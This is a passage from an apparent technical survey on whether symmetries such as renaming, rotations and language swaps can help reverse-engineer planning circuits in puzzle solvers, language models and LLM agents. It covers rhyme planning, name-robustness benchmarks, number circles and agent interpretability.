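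This is weaker evidence of causation than it appears. A network that confidently predicts every distance correctly satisfies the triangle equality automatically, so violations have to fall as accuracy approaches 100%. The penalty can also give the network new information. If the network has learned that d(a, b) = 2 and d(b, c) = 3, and the penalty encodes that b lies between a and c, the network can learn that d(a, c) = 5 even if that pair was never in the training data.

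For reverse engineering, the main problem is that the triangle equality and transitivity are not group actions. They relate three answers to each other, but they don't give us a transformation g that we can apply to an input, compose with another and undo. Without such a g, there are no orbits, and the condition f(g·x) = g·f(x) is undefined. The proof that an equivariant network has equivariant layers doesn't apply, and neither does weight tying. A network could satisfy transitivity perfectly without containing two matching parts.

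The graphs also have true symmetries. Rotating a cycle preserves all its distances, so d(g·u, g·v) = d(u, v). A simple path's only symmetry besides the identity is reversal, yet the triangle equality still determines all its distances from those between neighbours. Such a constraint can therefore help a network generalise even where there is almost no symmetry to use. Hwang and Park examined the shape of the representations but not the circuits that use them, so their work doesn't show whether constraints make a planner easier to understand.

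### Rubik's Cube

Rubik's Cube has no flat board, but its moves generate a group. Each of its about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states corresponds to the group element that produces it from the solved cube. *CayleyPy RL* (Chervov, Obozov and colleagues, 2026) treats puzzles of this kind as path-finding in a Cayley graph, which has a node for each group element and edges for the moves between them. A solution is a path to the identity, which is the solved state.

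A Cayley graph looks the same from every node. If we apply the same group element to both the start and the goal, the same sequence of moves still leads from one to the other. An agent that had to reach any requested state could use this symmetry to turn every problem into one whose goal is the solved cube.

But a cube solver's goal is the solved cube, and most elements of the group change that state. The remaining symmetries include the 48 rotations and reflections of the whole cube, with the colours renamed so that the solved state stays the same. These could reduce the work by a factor of at most 48, which is more than D4 offers but tiny compared with the number of states.

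Imposing the full group would ruin a solver. Some member of the group turns any state into any other, so an invariant estimate of the distance to the solved cube would be the same for every scramble. Finzi and colleagues can still construct equivariant layers for this group. They need to check only the six basic moves that generate it, because a layer that is equivariant under two transformations is also equivariant under their composite. The symmetrizer of van der Pol and colleagues averages over every member, which would be impossible for a group this large.

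*Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (2018) trained a neural network to help solve the cube, using states reached by scrambling a solved one. Takano (2021), in *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube*, trained a network to predict the last move of a random scramble, so that a program could undo the scramble one move at a time. This method gave a better trade-off between solution length and computation than the earlier solver DeepCubeA.

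Nobody seems to have published a reverse-engineered cube solver. The closest work, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), examined a network that controls how a robot hand manipulates the cube, not which moves solve it. It grouped 1,024 of the network's internal units by when they were active, and found groups that matched actions such as flipping the cube towards the palm.

A cube solver might also contain less planning than its performance suggests. Chervov and colleagues explain that such systems usually combine a network that suggests moves with a separate search program that corrects for its mistakes. A researcher looking for a planning circuit would therefore have to test the network on its own. The 48 rotations and reflections would provide a convenient check on any circuit found, since each turns a scramble into another whose solution is already known.

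## Does symmetry help with language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly reads its instructions and the results so far, then writes an action such as a command or a mouse click. Its task is given as text, so a symmetry of the task has to be a change to the text. Researchers have partly traced some planning circuits in language models, but mostly on short passages such as poems rather than on agents at work.

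### How a model plans a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how the model produced this line, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's feedforward layers using 30 million sparse features, and traced which features activated which others.

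1. At the word "it", features for the sound of the rhyme become active.
2. At the line break, these activate features for words that would fit, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. Partway through the second line, the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which lead the model to write "like".
4. At the end of the line, they lead it to write "rabbit".

Step 3 is the evidence that the model works backward from its goal. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". Injecting a "green" feature changed the last word only when they injected it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 other poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word 70% of the time.

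The traced graph explains only this one couplet. The method fixes the attention patterns at their values on this prompt and adds correction terms for the transcoder's errors on it, and both would be different for another poem. The 25 poems show that planned-word features can work in other poems, but Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The Sokoban network's plan extension kernels are a more general explanation, because they are weights that the network applies at every square of every board.

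Models differ in where they store the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, which also uses the line break, Ma and Rui found that five attention heads carry the rhyme there from the end of the first line. Changing only what passed through those heads switched the rhyme in 57% of samples, nearly as many as replacing the whole state at the line break. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the effect in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Injecting a feature worked mainly at the last token of the prompt, and a later correction to the paper reports that the line break has no causal effect. In the paper's main example, the last token comes directly before the rhyming word, so the experiment shows little about planning ahead.

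Researchers also disagree about how much these models plan. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) shifted the rhyme in 23 open models by adding a vector at a single token near the end of the first line. They also deleted the last word of each second line and asked the model to fill it in without seeing the first line. Every model restored the rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line had been chosen to fit it. Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in Qwen-3 models. In most couplets, these models begin the second line without much of a plan, detect that the line is about to end, and then retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. Changing the rhyme features changed the rhyme, but the words before it did not make the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have separate planning mechanisms for choosing between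 "a" and "an" and for rhyming, rather than a single planning circuit.

There is less work on tasks closer to an agent's. *Unlocking the Future* (2024) studies look-ahead in two 7-billion-parameter models that fill in missing steps in block-stacking plans. The models receive the correct earlier steps each time, so their answers don't show whether they could complete a whole plan on their own.

### Which changes to a text are symmetries?

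To use a change as a symmetry, a researcher must be able to undo it, combine it with other changes, and check that the model's answer changes to match.

| Change | Undo | Combine | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming objects or actions | Yes, if no two share a new name | Yes | A program can restore the names and run the plan |
| Reordering independent facts | Yes | Yes | A program can run the plan, but in prose someone must decide which facts are independent |
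| Paraphrase | Not in general | Loosely, because the meaning drifts | Usually needs judgement |
| Translation | Roughly | Roughly | Easy only for answers such as numbers or "yes" |

Renaming and reordering are permutations, so they form groups, as they did for planners with named objects. Paraphrasing does not act as a group on token sequences, because it can't always be undone. For example, if a rule turns "the box weighs a lot" into "the box is heavy" and leaves "the box is heavy" unchanged, both sentences give the same result, and no rule can recover the original from it.

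We could treat paraphrase as a group by sorting all sentences into classes with the same meaning and allowing every permutation that keeps each sentence in its class. But the classes would lack clear boundaries, because each sentence in a chain of paraphrases can be close in meaning to the one before while the last means something different from the first. Even with perfect classes, the group would be of little use for reverse engineering. It can shuffle each class independently, so it gives no common rule, like a quarter turn, that relates the feature for one situation to the feature for another. For an agent choosing an action, it requires only that all paraphrases of an instruction lead to the same action. This invariance is worth testing, but it doesn't show which parts of the network are copies of one another.

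### Do current models still plan when the names change?

Researchers have tested renaming most often in Blocksworld, where an agent restacks blocks. In the renamed version, "pick up" might become "attack" throughout the rules and the problem. The formal task stays the same, but this is a harsher test than swapping the names of two blocks, because the original action names hint at what the actions do.

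In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) replaced all names with random strings in 360 new problems from eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. The models used no tools, and a program checked every plan. The table shows how many problems each system solved.

| System | Original names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
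| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The names have little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall performance, and they may have even less effect on newer models. But its total doesn't show every change. It solved seven fewer problems in one domain and four more in another, and at least 22 problems must have changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since these models choose their words partly at random.

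Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, and in four of the eight domains it recognised the familiar puzzle behind them. It lost seven problems in total in those four domains and seven in the other four, so recognition doesn't explain its success. But a model that first works out what the names mean and then plans as usual would not need a separate mechanism for each set of names. It would resemble the motion planner that got its symmetry from a good choice of coordinates.

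Some models can undo the renaming when asked. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini produced successful plans 60% of the time under one method of obscuring names, and 98% of the time when asked to translate the names back into meaningful ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, depended more on the names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave it the same set of 40 Blocksworld problems repeatedly, replacing more of the names with meaningless ones each time, and its success rate fell from 67.5% to 40%.

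### What happens inside the model when the names change?

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) examined this in QwQ-32B, an open model that writes long chains of reasoning. They gave it 300 Blocksworld puzzles under 15 sets of misleading or meaningless names. At regular points in the reasoning, they averaged the model's activations over mentions of each action, then subtracted the average over all actions.

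Early in the reasoning, the activations for "pick up" differed depending on which set of names was used. They grew more alike until about 7,000 tokens in, while the activations for different actions moved apart. By then, activations in the deeper layers grouped by what an action did rather than by its name. The model became more invariant to names as it processed its own reasoning. QwQ's base model, which had not been trained to reason at length, showed much the same change when it was given the same text.

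To test whether these activations matter, Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged them over all the sets of names and mixed the result into an early part of the reasoning. This improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, and it helped more than using activations from a single set of names. Replacing each action's activations with their averaged version also worked better than replacing them with the averaged version for a different action. However, the average gains were small, and in early layers even random vectors helped, perhaps by weakening the misleading meanings of the words.

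QwQ's behaviour is still far from symmetric. It solved 96% of the puzzles with their normal names, but between 5% and 47% when the names were changed. It did worst when the new names had a logic of their own, such as "open" and "close". An explanation of its planning under one set of names may therefore not apply under another, especially early in the reasoning.

### Circles for dates and numbers

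The clearest symmetry found inside language models so far involves the calendar and arithmetic. In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the months of the year on another. Moving forward one day corresponds to a seventh of a turn, and the seven possible rotations form a cyclic group. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Saturday.

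As whole numbers increase, their last digits repeat in a cycle, like weekdays. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed in 2025 that three mid-sized models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a line for the number's size with several circles. On one circle, each step of 1 is a tenth of a turn. To add 36 and 59, a model can add six tenths of a turn to nine tenths. The result is one full turn and five tenths, so the answer ends in 5. The line gives the answer's rough size. This is the clock algorithm from small networks that learn modular addition, with extra parts to track size.

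Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly splits addition between two paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out the last digit. The second path uses features that resemble entries in an addition table, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". This same feature helps the model predict the year in a journal citation, which requires adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

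One rotation rule would cover all last digits, whereas a full addition table has 55 entries even if the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. The table and the circle may describe the same structure, since sparse features tend to cut a circle into arcs. If so, a researcher who looked only at the separate features would miss the symmetry that connects them. However, these circles explain arithmetic, and nobody seems to have shown that a language-model agent uses a similar structure to choose its next actions.

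### The same circuit in several languages

Features shared between languages are the best reason to hope that symmetry could help more broadly. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found largely the same circuit each time. Features for "small" and for opposites lead to features for "large", while separate features track the language and select the right word. Of the 27 features they labelled as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages.

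Researchers can swap each part separately. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in all three languages. Replacing the features that detect French with those for another language changed only the language of the answer. Swapping two languages in the activations is easy to undo, unlike translating a text, so researchers may find a cleaner symmetry inside the network than in its input text.

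This symmetry isn't exact either. Only 10 of the 27 features were important enough to appear in the simplified graphs for all three prompts. English also acts as a default, because the shared features for "large" often promote the English word more strongly than the words in other languages. The overlap between languages was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

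Models also reuse circuits for different entities. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. It handles Oakland the same way, going through California to Sacramento, and replacing the Texas features with the California ones changes its answer from Austin to Sacramento. A researcher might therefore explain this circuit once and apply the explanation to many cities. But Dallas also has a direct connection to Austin that skips Texas, and another city might not have one. Swapping Dallas and Oakland is also a symmetry only for questions that treat the two cities alike, unlike a question about which is nearer the Pacific.

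One informal proposal on an AI safety forum is to use translation to test what a model means. The tester asks the model a yes-or-no question in English, such as whether to take some action, then has it translate the question into German and answer again. If the answers agree, the model is "language-equivariant" on that question. For longer answers, the model also judges whether one is a fair translation of the other. The idea is untested, and a model that answers "yes" to everything would pass. Because the same model translates, answers and judges, one misunderstanding could affect every step. Matching answers also wouldn't show that the same circuit produced them.

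### What changes when the model is an agent?

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a position paper with a case study by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, says that interpretability work on language-model agents barely exists. It argues that the usual methods rely on conditions that agents violate. The cause of a mistake may be spread over many components and positions. The input changes after every action, so no two steps are directly comparable. Part of what determines the outcome, such as a website, lies outside the model.

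The case study concerns a web agent running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agent had to choose each action from a list, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, it might type into a search box that didn't exist. The best of many attempts to fix this by strengthening some components and weakening others corrected only 8.9% of these mistakes. Probes could partly predict a mistake before the model had written anything, and steering with a probe's direction corrected 85% of mistakes but spoiled 7% of valid actions.

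Aghzal and colleagues then changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list. This is close to an ideal symmetry, because a program can convert either list into the other and the available actions stay the same. The same steering now corrected only 58% of mistakes. The direction evidently depended on the format as well as the mistake, so a researcher who tested it on only one format would have overestimated how general it was.

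An agent's tools and memory make even exact symmetries harder to apply. To rename a file, a researcher has to change its name in the instructions, the agent's notes and everything the tools return, then restore the original name in each command before the tool runs it. A program can do this in a simulated environment, but a live website may keep changing during the test.

Agents also often write down their plans, so a researcher can rename the objects in a task and compare the plans written before and after, without examining the network's internals. But a written plan may not describe the computation that produced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described adding the ones and carrying the 1, but Lindsey and colleagues had traced a different method inside the model. A long plan also takes thousands of runs of the network, one per token, and a circuit traced at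 one token explains only one of those runs.

Symmetry could still help with a problem Aghzal and colleagues describe. Patching requires two inputs that differ in a single controlled way, and they could not find such pairs in their web data. When they tried to create pairs by deleting the action the agent had chosen, the agent made a mistake in only 38% of cases, and the two runs then diverged. Reordering or reformatting the list of actions at one recorded step would produce a matched pair without changing the task. If the agent chooses a valid action in one version and invents one in the other, a researcher can patch activations between the two runs to find where the difference arises. These pairs would reveal only mistakes that depend on order or format, not those the agent makes in every version.
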